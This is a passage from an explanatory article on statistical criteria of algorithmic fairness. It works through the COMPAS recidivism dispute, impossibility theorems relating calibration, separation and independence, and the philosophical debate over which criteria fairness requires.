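Here α is a small tolerance, and a person's true probability is her chance of having outcome 1, given all the information available to the algorithm. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so in practice an auditor compares v with the share of people in T(v) whose outcome was 1. (The formal definition makes allowances for sets that are too small to judge.)

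Multicalibration prevents the court from giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 if the collection of groups C includes the employed members of A. Suppose 400 members of A have steady jobs and 100 of them reoffend, while 400 of the other 600 do. A score of 0.5 is right for A as a whole but twice the 25% rate among the employed members.

The sets in C need not involve protected traits. They can be any reasonably large sets that a simple computation, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four features, can pick out from the data. This is meant to keep an algorithm from missing differences it could have found. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not require calibration on every possible set, because that would amount to perfect prediction. They prove that an existing predictor can be made multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

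They state explicitly that multicalibration does not address unfairness in the data. If arrest records exaggerate how often members of A reoffend, a multicalibrated score will reproduce the exaggeration in every subgroup. Sparse records can also leave the guarantee very weak. If the court's files record only each defendant's group, scoring all of A at 0.5 and all of B at 0.2 is multicalibrated, because no computation on those files could tell one member of A from another.

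## Why the fairness criteria conflict

In the two-group example, the court classifier's flags were equally reliable in both groups, but its false positive rate was 20% in one group and 5% in the other. In 2016, journalists and a software company argued publicly over a real tool with the same pattern, and much of the theory of conflicting fairness criteria grew out of that dispute.

### The COMPAS dispute

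COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a flag. For the people they could follow for two years, their counts give these rates:

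| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not, and COMPAS rated 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates and that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table suggests.

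ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the charge about base rates in two ways. First, it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and actual reoffending. But separation already compares reoffenders with other reoffenders, so this result extends ProPublica's first finding without answering Northpointe's defence. Second, it cited the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending,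 and those odds were lower for white defendants to begin with.

When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. This disparity was larger than when it also counted medium scores, which answers the complaint that it should not have included them.

Later work supported both sides' main figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and that its positive predictive values roughly matched at ProPublica's cutoff and every higher one. The error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs. (The data have flaws. ProPublica estimated that about 4% of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets,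 so the base rates in particular may be inexact.)

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates can affect sentences. Suppose a court gives 12 months to unflagged defendants and 24 months to flagged ones. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the gap in average sentence between Black and white defendants is the 12 extra months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates is 0.214, so the average sentences differ by about two and a half months.

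### Equal reliability and unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. The classifier rightly flags TPR × p × N people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. The PPV fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. At a PPV of 0.8, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. In general:

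FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the two-group example, both groups have a TPR and a PPV of 0.8, so the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Group A's base rate of 50% makes the first factor 1 and the false positive rate 0.2. Group B's base rate of 20% makes the first factor 0.25 and the false positive rate 0.05. Both false positive rates match the original table.

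The reason is that group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags, 400 against 160. If flags are equally reliable in both groups, A must also get more wrong ones, 100 against 40. A's wrong flags also fall within a smaller group, because only 500 of its members would not reoffend, compared with 800 in B.

The identity also shows how far base rates explain the COMPAS figures. If the tool had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. If it had instead had the same false positive and false negative rates for white defendants as for Black defendants, only 51% of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. Northpointe could then have objected that a flag was weaker evidence of reoffending for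 white defendants than for Black defendants.

The result has an exception when the PPV is 1 in both groups, because the identity then makes both false positive rates zero, whatever the base rates. A classifier that caught 80% of reoffenders in each group and never flagged anyone else would therefore have equal error rates and equal PPVs without being perfect. It would still violate sufficiency, because unflagged members of A would reoffend more often than unflagged members of B.

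### The same conflict for risk scores

The conflict remains if a court uses probabilities in place of flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can satisfy both calibration within groups and balance (equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome) only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

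The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people whose outcome is 0, and y the average score of people whose outcome is 1. Balance makes x the same in both groups, and y too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, since 70% of the people who score 0.7 have outcome 1, and likewise at every other score. So in a group with base rate p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

which is the same as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If y were less than 1, x/(1 − y) would have to equal p/(1 − p). One number cannot equal p/(1 − p) for two different base rates, so y must be 1, and then x must be 0. As scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone whose outcome is 1 must score exactly 1, and everyone else exactly 0.

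The calibrated version of the court's system gave flagged people a score of 0.8, unflagged members of A 0.2 and unflagged members of B 0.05. The average score for people who would not reoffend is 0.32 in A and 0.0875 in B. For reoffenders, the averages are 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B. Each group's two averages, weighted by the number of people each covers, combine to the group's base rate, as the equation requires, but they can't both match across groups.

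The two exceptions are of limited use. When base rates are equal, a court can satisfy every condition by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but a judge could not use that score to distinguish one person from another. More informative scores may also satisfy the conditions, and finding the best one is a separate problem. Perfect prediction requires features that fully determine the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues already assume that the algorithm has the exact frequency of the outcome for every combination of features, so more records of the same kind would not help. Replacing the algorithm with a judge would not help either, because the proof applies to any method of assigning probabilities to people.

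Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score violates each condition by at most a small amount ε, the situation must be close to one of the two exceptions, and it gets closer as ε shrinks. A court cannot get a simple rule from the general statement for how large a gap it must accept.

### Any two of the three criteria

The conflict covers all three families of group criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola give short proofs that, when base rates differ, any two can hold together only in degenerate cases:

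| Pair of criteria | When both can hold despite unequal base rates |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | The score carries no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | The score sorts people perfectly |
| Independence and sufficiency | Never |

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict because a classifier flags a share FPR + p × (TPR − FPR) of a group, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the flagged shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, so people with outcome 1 are no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer study. A third of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers.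 In both groups, the bank selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies both criteria, but the selection is no better than a random draw.

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, have a practical concern because many legal and professional frameworks rely on independence. They recommend first checking whether base rates differ, since enforcing independence may otherwise give the groups unequal error rates without anyone noticing.

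The conflict between the last pair in the table is the simplest to explain. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the outcome is as frequent at any given score in one group as in the other, then the two groups must have the same base rate. That contradicts the assumption that their base rates differ.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes a score that satisfies both separation and sufficiency but is badly calibrated. It gives 0.8 to everyone whose outcome is 1 and 0.75 to everyone else. This is hardly an exception to the conflict between the two criteria, because anyone who knew how the scores worked could use them to predict every outcome perfectly.

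Nielsen and Stewart also warn that researchers use the name "equalized odds" for at least three conditions and sometimes misreport the theorems as a result. The strongest requires scores to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome. A second requires only equal average scores among those people, and a third only equal error rates at one threshold. Neither of these two implies the other. Suppose one group has two reoffenders, who score 1/3 and 2/3, and the other has one, who scores 1/2. The averages match, but a court that flags everyone above 0.4 misses half of the first group's reoffenders and none of the second's.

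### An accounting identity

Since real systems violate at least one criterion, a designer needs to know how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for yes-or-no outcomes. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. Then:

weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

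Miscalibration here compares people with the same score. For each score, the frequency of the outcome in A minus its frequency in B is multiplied by the share of the population with that score, by A's share of those people and by B's share of them. The first term is the sum of these products over all scores. Error imbalance compares people with the same outcome. It is the sum, over the two outcomes, of A's average score minus B's, weighted in the same way. On the right, the mean squared error measures how inaccurate the score is, and the bracket measures how much more common members of A are among people with outcome 1 than among people with outcome 0.

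To apply this to the court's classifier, we can turn its flags into scores. Of the 700 flagged people, 560 reoffended, so their score is 0.8. Of the 1,300 unflagged people, 140 reoffended, so their score is about 0.108. The mean squared error of these scores is about 0.1185. Group A makes up 71.4% of reoffenders and 38.5% of people who did not reoffend, a difference of about 0.330. The right-hand side is therefore about 0.0391.

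On the left, flagged people contribute nothing because the PPV is 0.8 in both groups. Among unflagged people, the share who reoffended, called the false omission rate, is 20% in A and 5% in B. This difference contributes 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.0231. Reoffenders also contribute nothing because the true positive rates are equal. Among people who did not reoffend, the false positive rates differ by 0.15 and a flag raises the score by 0.692. With the same weights as before, this contributes 0.0160, for a total of 0.0391.

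The total depends on which system the court uses. The table compares the original flags with the two alternatives from the discussion of definitions: the score calibrated within each group, and the classifier that wrongly flags another 120 members of B to equalise the error rates.

| System | Miscalibration | Error imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 0.0231 | 0.0160 | 0.0391 |
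| Score calibrated within groups | 0 | 0.0379 | 0.0379 |
| Flags with equal error rates | 0.0496 | 0 | 0.0496 |

The identity directly implies Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because if both terms on the left are zero, either the mean squared error is zero or the two groups have equal base rates. If a designer keeps accuracy constant, they can only move unfairness from one term to the other, and reducing accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin therefore call accuracy and fairness complements, contrary to the usual view that they trade off. This holds for total unfairness but not for each term. In the table, the score calibrated within groups is more accurate than the original flags, yet its error imbalance is more than twice as large.

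The total is also a net figure. If a system overrates members of A who would not reoffend and underrates those who would, the two errors partly cancel, though the people harmed by one gain nothing from the other. The weights are small wherever few people share a score or nearly all of them belong to one group, so severe mistreatment of a few people may barely change the total. Elzayn and Goldin present the identity as a description of what is possible and do not imply that such offsets are acceptable. They also note that it cannot be used to detect errors in the recorded outcomes.

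They tested the identity on COMPAS data and on three other standard datasets, covering income, credit and bank marketing. On each dataset, they trained four kinds of model with a growing number of features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell, closely following the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that it still holds under the approximations needed with limited data.

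In the second, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries and found that methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. Most also reduced accuracy, which raised the total. They then trained a model with a penalty on error imbalance, weighted by a number λ. As λ grew, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose. When the penalty covered only reoffenders, the COMPAS model's imbalance among people who did not reoffend grew until it changed direction.

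### Outcomes that are not yes or no

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In a lending version of Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, Y is the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender's only feature shows whether a borrower will repay more than half. The lender predicts the average for each half, 0.75 for borrowers who will and 0.25 for those who won't. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to repayment.

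Members of A repay 70% on average and members of B repay 30%, and the predictions are far from perfect. Calibration still holds exactly, because among people with the same prediction, both groups repay the same amount on average. Balance also holds exactly, because people who repay the same amount always get the same prediction.

This exception is narrow. The lender knows without error which half each borrower falls in, and the groups differ in no other respect, so it perfectly predicts the only part of the outcome that is related to group membership. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict returns if A's share of borrowers rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome itself. The lender's predictions break the second condition by jumping from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point.

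### Why no checklist is long enough

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal and the system passes every test on the list. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game in which players try to catch every creature. If no system can meet every criterion, a regulator might require only the most important ones, but meeting those would not certify that a system is fair.

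In this framework, a criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of people's features. Suppose the only criterion compares the average number of previous arrests. Everyone in one group has one arrest, while half the people in the other have none and half have two. The averages match, but a rule that flags anyone with two arrests would flag nobody in the first group and half of the second. Adding a criterion that compares the shares flagged by this rule would detect the difference, but if the number of arrests can take more values, some other pair of groups will meet both criteria and still differ. With m criteria, the difference between the groups' distributions must satisfy m equations, plus one more because each group's shares add up to 100%. If the data can take at least m + 2 values, a nonzero difference can satisfy all these equations.

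The theorem uses a very demanding standard of fairness. A list certifies fairness only if passing it guarantees that the two groups' data have identical distributions. If they do, any algorithm that ignores group membership treats the groups alike by every such test. But real groups nearly always differ in some way, such as average age, and that doesn't necessarily make a decision unjust. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application. They also show that a limited class of tests can be certified. For example, if a regulator cares only about criteria that are linear combinations of ten features, checking the ten averages is enough.

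Even under the demanding standard, passing a few well-chosen tests can greatly reduce the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola derived the best possible tests for three datasets and measured how much difference remained once the tests were passed. On COMPAS data, the difference was too small to measure after two tests.

Fair representation learning is a popular attempt to avoid the problem by changing the data. An algorithm converts people's records into new features that hide group membership, so that any model trained on them will be fair. To guarantee this, the features must satisfy both independence and separation. When base rates differ, such features carry no information about the outcome, for the same reason that the mortgage bank had to select at random.

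Features that hide group membership imperfectly can still be useful. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap between the groups' flag rates, and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

The left-hand side measures how informative the flags are. By ProPublica's counts, this value was 0.29 for white defendants and slightly less for Black defendants, and the base rates differed by 0.12. The bound therefore requires ε + ρ to be at least 0.035. For COMPAS the sum was about 0.45, so unequal base rates alone don't force gaps that large in flag rates and error rates. Removing most of the gap is possible in principle, but it would require using different standards for the two groups and giving up the equal reliability that Northpointe defended.

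Matsui Smola and Smola show how to reach the bound by setting a partly random threshold for each group, up to the point where more information requires unequal error rates. They also trained three existing kinds of fair representation, and most fell well short of the bound.

### Approximate fairness and weaker criteria

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which courts and banks don't need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of allowing small violations of the criteria. According to Elzayn and Goldin's summary, this can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, and it gets easier as models improve.

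Chouldechova's identity shows that the size of the conflict depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how accurate the predictions are. With base rates of 50% and 20%, and a TPR and PPV of 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points. If the TPR and PPV rise to 0.9, the gap halves to 7.5 points. With base rates of 30% and 25%, the gap is only about 2 points when the TPR and PPV are 0.8, and about 1 point when they are 0.9. A regulator that tolerated gaps of 5 points would see no conflict in the last two cases.

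COMPAS is a harder case because it was less accurate and the base rates were 12 points apart. If white defendants' true and false positive rates had both been 5 points lower than Black defendants' rates, the positive predictive values would still have differed by about 11 points.

Another reply is to apply each criterion to a different stage of a decision. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that a score can be calibrated within groups while the classifier built on it has equal error rates. The classifier's flags don't satisfy sufficiency, but a judge who also sees the scores still has calibrated information about each defendant.

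Nielsen and Stewart keep separation and look for a weaker substitute for calibration. Earlier attempts had failed. Base rate tracking, for example, is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal average scores for people with the same outcome. Nielsen and Stewart propose Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a quarter of a group reoffends and every member scores above 0.25, the system has exaggerated the group's risk. Spanning rules this out without comparing the group to another.

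Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and Spanning is compatible with even the strongest form of equalized odds. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example, one of three people in the first group and two of three in the second have outcome 1. Everyone with outcome 1 scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3. But these scores, like the ones of 0.8 and 0.75, separate people by outcome perfectly. Their example with a yes-or-no classifier is more realistic, since it misses half the people with outcome 1 in each group and flags nobody wrongly. But Spanning requires very little of a classifier, which passes if it flags some but not all members of each group.

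Nielsen and Stewart argue that Spanning still preserves something valuable in calibration. A score that satisfied Spanning for every possible group, including groups of one person, would have to be perfect, but a score can satisfy sufficiency for every group and still be wrong about everyone. They propose Spanning as one of several necessary conditions for fairness. They also include equalized odds, though some philosophers deny that it is necessary.

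They also discuss the objection that a company could satisfy Spanning by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that this might upset the balance of errors, and that nobody can guarantee equal error rates without knowing the outcomes in advance. The reply is sound if error rates must be exactly equal, but much weaker if any difference is allowed. Group A has 500 members who would not reoffend, and raising one of their scores from 0.2 to 1 raises their average score by less than 0.002.

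## Whether the statistical criteria capture fairness

When base rates differ between groups, no realistic system can satisfy both calibration within groups and separation. That makes unfairness unavoidable only if fairness requires both, and many philosophers deny that it does. They disagree about which criteria fairness requires, and some think it requires none.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, checks which criteria an obviously fair prediction method violates. If a perfectly fair method can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. In his example, people randomly receive coins with different biases, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. Each person's score is the chance on their coin's label,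 and the algorithm predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Then 9 + 1 people in room A get heads, and 6 + 4 people in room B, so the base rate is 50% in both. If a prediction of heads counts as a flag, the results are:

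| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who got tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

Calibration within groups holds, because three quarters of the people who score 0.75 get heads, and the other scores also match the share of people who get heads. The algorithm fails all eight comparisons in the table, as well as two ratios that Hedden considers. Room B gets more errors because its coins are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict. Unequal base rates do not contribute to these failures.

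Hedden concludes that of the eleven criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. The coin case cannot show that calibration is required, since an algorithm that reads accurate labels will always be calibrated. He argues for it separately, on the grounds that a score should carry the same evidential weight in every group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he notes that it can conflict with ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that every coin had a bias of 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, only an algorithm that used the rooms could be calibrated. If he had to choose, Hedden would let the algorithm use group membership.

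He concedes that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B for generations, and being in a room does not affect how a coin lands. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. He also offers a version without coins, in which any well-calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults for borrowers who are assigned to rooms at random. Some borrowers may have poor records because of past injustice, and the error rates in the two rooms may differ, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

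### The reply that people are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the case refutes the general claim, but they deny that it tells us much about real systems. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeat a defendant's release in this way, so it has to rely on what similar defendants did. Similarly, to estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers might follow 1,000 people of that age and use the share who died as each person's risk. Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions based on other people's data conflict with a person's claim to be treated as an individual. Other moral reasons can outweigh this claim, for instance if the prediction prevents a greater harm. But then fairness may impose further conditions on who bears the errors, and equalized odds may be one of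 them. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) says only that the criteria "could" still be necessary in some cases.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a modified coin case. A factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels come from tosses of other coins in the batch. Society has decided to allocate a scarce good by lottery and uses the coins to do so. The predictions now depend on data about other cases and still seem fair. This does not fully meet the objection, because the coins in a batch are identical, unlike the people an algorithm groups together. Hedden's version with borrowers is a better answer, since it can use the kind of prediction that Viganò and colleagues have in mind. But it still lacks groups with a history, and several of Hedden's critics think that history is what matters.

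### Whether calibration makes a score mean the same for everyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Lily Hu's objection to the argument for calibration. A score can be calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, but calibrating it for every group they belong to would require perfect prediction, because people who reoffend are also a group. Hu therefore rejects the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to.

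A defender can reply that only some groups matter. Benjamin Eva, another philosopher who judges scores by their accuracy, accepts that no realistic score is calibrated for all groups and is mainly interested in socially significant ones, such as races and sexes. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If "meaning the same thing" made a score fair, there would be no reason to consider only groups such as races and sexes. Choosing those groups has to be justified by their social position, and Hedden's argument was not supposed to depend on that.

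Eva himself doubts that calibration is always necessary. He divides insurance applicants by age, a protected trait, and by credit score, which is relevant to the decision. Suppose that among both young and old drivers, half have good credit and a 10% risk of an accident, and half have poor credit and a 30% risk. An insurer that scores everyone at 20% is calibrated for the young and for the old, but not for the four groups formed by combining age and credit. This scoring seems crude, but not biased against either age group.

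His alternative, base rate tracking, requires gaps between groups' average scores to match the gaps between their base rates. It rests on the intuition that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair if one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes requires ignoring such differences. Airports screen every passenger's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people would think it unfair to screen only the riskier passengers.

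Fleisher describes a case that counts against both criteria. A city must decide which homes to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black residents. A child could be poisoned if the city misses a home, and treatment is cheap, so the city's system gives every home the maximum score of 10. A 10 then indicates a higher risk for Black homeowners than for white ones, and the average scores are equal although the base rates are not, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. Hedden could answer that giving every home a 10 is a decision to treat them all, while his claim concerns predictions. He could say the same of Fleisher's other example, a college that deliberately gives Black applicants higher scores to redress past injustice. The college could keep its predictions calibrated and admit the two groups at different thresholds. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness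 requirement*, also describe one case in which violating calibration is unfair and another in which it isn't, depending on how the quality of the scores affects people's welfare.

### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are not part of fairness. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 wrongly get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

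Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that the difference in false positive rates between the sections gives him no further complaint, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1. Long adds a variation in which the teacher grades section 1 more harshly, so that only 75% of its Bs are correct. Filbert should then prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate is still higher.

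Long thinks fairness depends on the threshold at which a score leads to a decision. Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, he favours a single threshold if mistakes are equally bad for everyone, though he adds that the score must then be calibrated. He thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, and if it does, a higher threshold for them may be fair. Equalising false positive rates also changes thresholds, but it does so in response to base rates, without regard to anyone's interests. If a programme gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, for example, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black people, who would get less help than white people at the same risk.

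Long also explains why equal false positive rates look like equality of opportunity. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip and 30 have to stay behind, a fair lottery gives each of them the same 20% chance of exclusion. Equal false positive rates resemble that lottery. But a court does not know which defendants would not reoffend, so it cannot hold a lottery among them.

One of Hedden's supporting claims is too general. He says that with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. But a room where 12 of the 20 coins always landed heads and the other 8 never did would have a higher base rate than his room B (60% compared with 50%) and a lower false positive rate (0% compared with 40%). This does not affect his argument about Filbert.

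The grading example leaves one complaint unanswered. If the teacher ignores sections and still misjudges 40% of the A papers in section 2, compared with 10% in section 1, then good papers in section 2 must look more like B papers to her. Moving Filbert to section 1 would not help him, but her method is still worse at recognising good work from his section. David Grant calls this kind of problem evidentiary unfairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, people from poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan often lack the features that lenders associate with repayment, so they struggle to show that they differ from their neighbours.

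### The case for comparing errors

Philosophers who defend error rates as a measure of fairness usually ask whether a decision maker gives equal weight to each group's interests. A court that jails people on weak evidence cares more about preventing crime than about avoiding wrongful detention, and it would be unfair to weigh these goals differently for Black and white defendants. Deborah Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives per false negative among Black defendants and about 0.75 among white defendants.

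Hellman regards a difference like this as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Babic and Johnson King also treat it only as evidence. The coin case supports their caution. Room A has three false positives and one false negative, and room B has four of each, even though the algorithm uses the same threshold in both rooms and the base rates are equal.

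Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its designers could improve its predictions for the disadvantaged group without making those for the advantaged group unreasonably worse. They add that if the model performs worse because of past injustice, people who use it anyway reinforce that injustice. The algorithm in the coin case is not unfair by this standard. Although it makes twice as many errors in room B, nobody could improve it, and the people in room B are not disadvantaged. Designers of real systems can act on the proposal, for example by collecting better data on the group for which the model is less accurate. The proposal leaves open how much accuracy one group can reasonably lose to improve accuracy for another.

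Lazar and Stone argue that predictions have their own standards of justice, separate from those for decisions, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them. In a handout on their paper, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar places this view between two others. "Minimalists" want engineers to look only at a model's performance and leave social costs to policymakers, while "maximalists" want engineers to build just societies, not only algorithms.

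### Risk distributions and policies that are worse for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, explain why error rates are a poor guide to how a decision maker treats two groups. They simulated two populations with the same average risk and applied the same threshold to both, but the false positive rates differed because the risk distributions had different shapes. Whether a court applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is just high enough for detention, but a false positive rate also reflects people far above or below the threshold. Researchers who study human judges may have to infer the threshold from such averages, but they can read an algorithm's threshold directly.

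Equalising error rates can also make people worse off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening for diabetes, where the best policy is to test everyone whose risk is above 1.5%. Under that policy, the share of people with diabetes who go untested differs between racial groups. Closing the gap would mean testing some white patients below the threshold and leaving some Asian patients above it untested. Suppose the clinic tests 100 white patients with a 1% risk and stops testing 100 Asian patients with a 2% risk. It would find one case and miss two, and the white patients would undergo a test whose inconvenience outweighs its expected benefit. Because tests are not scarce in this example, neither group benefits from the change.

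College places are scarce, and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. A later, five-author version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper proves that common fairness criteria nearly always lead to a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted under another policy. The criteria in this example are causal ones, which consider whether an applicant would graduate if admitted and if rejected. To satisfy one prominent definition, the college would have to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. The paper therefore recommends stating the goals and choosing a policy that serves them. A 2019 bill in Idaho, which did not pass, would have written a fairness criterion into law by requiring equal error rates in pretrial risk tools.

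This is a strong argument against anyone who wants equal error rates to help a disadvantaged group. It is weaker against someone who thinks fairness limits how a college may pursue its goals, since such limits normally have drawbacks. But they would have to explain why a policy is unfair if the group they want to protect would prefer it. The alternative also requires someone to state the goals and estimate the risks correctly, which is hard with biased records.

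### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating the violation of a statistical criterion as evidence of unfairness, rather than debating whether any criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness. He collects counterexamples to both claims and shows how to construct more in almost any setting. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can touch weapons. The strength of the evidence depends on what else the investigator knows.

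On this view, the criteria are like clues, so it isn't puzzling that they can conflict. Suppose a lender offers a score that people can use to judge whether they could repay a loan. A fair score should be calibrated, and if base rates differ between groups, its false positive rates will differ too, so the difference is no sign of unfairness. In bail decisions, Fleisher gives more weight to false positive rates because they show who is harmed by unnecessary detention. Given background knowledge about race and policing, he would expect these rates to be roughly equal for Black and white defendants if the justice system were fair. By contrast, women reoffend less often than men, and few people would take a resulting gap in false positive rates as proof that courts are unfair to men.

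The main rival view holds that each criterion is a real requirement, but only in certain settings. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari derive these settings from the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. When a school gives cash to pupils who would otherwise drop out, need justifies the payment, so pupils with the same need should have the same chance of getting it, as separation requires. Fleisher replies that the school might favour Black pupils to redress past wrongs, or pay everyone who applies. Either policy could be fair, but the first would violate separation in a setting where it was supposed to be required.

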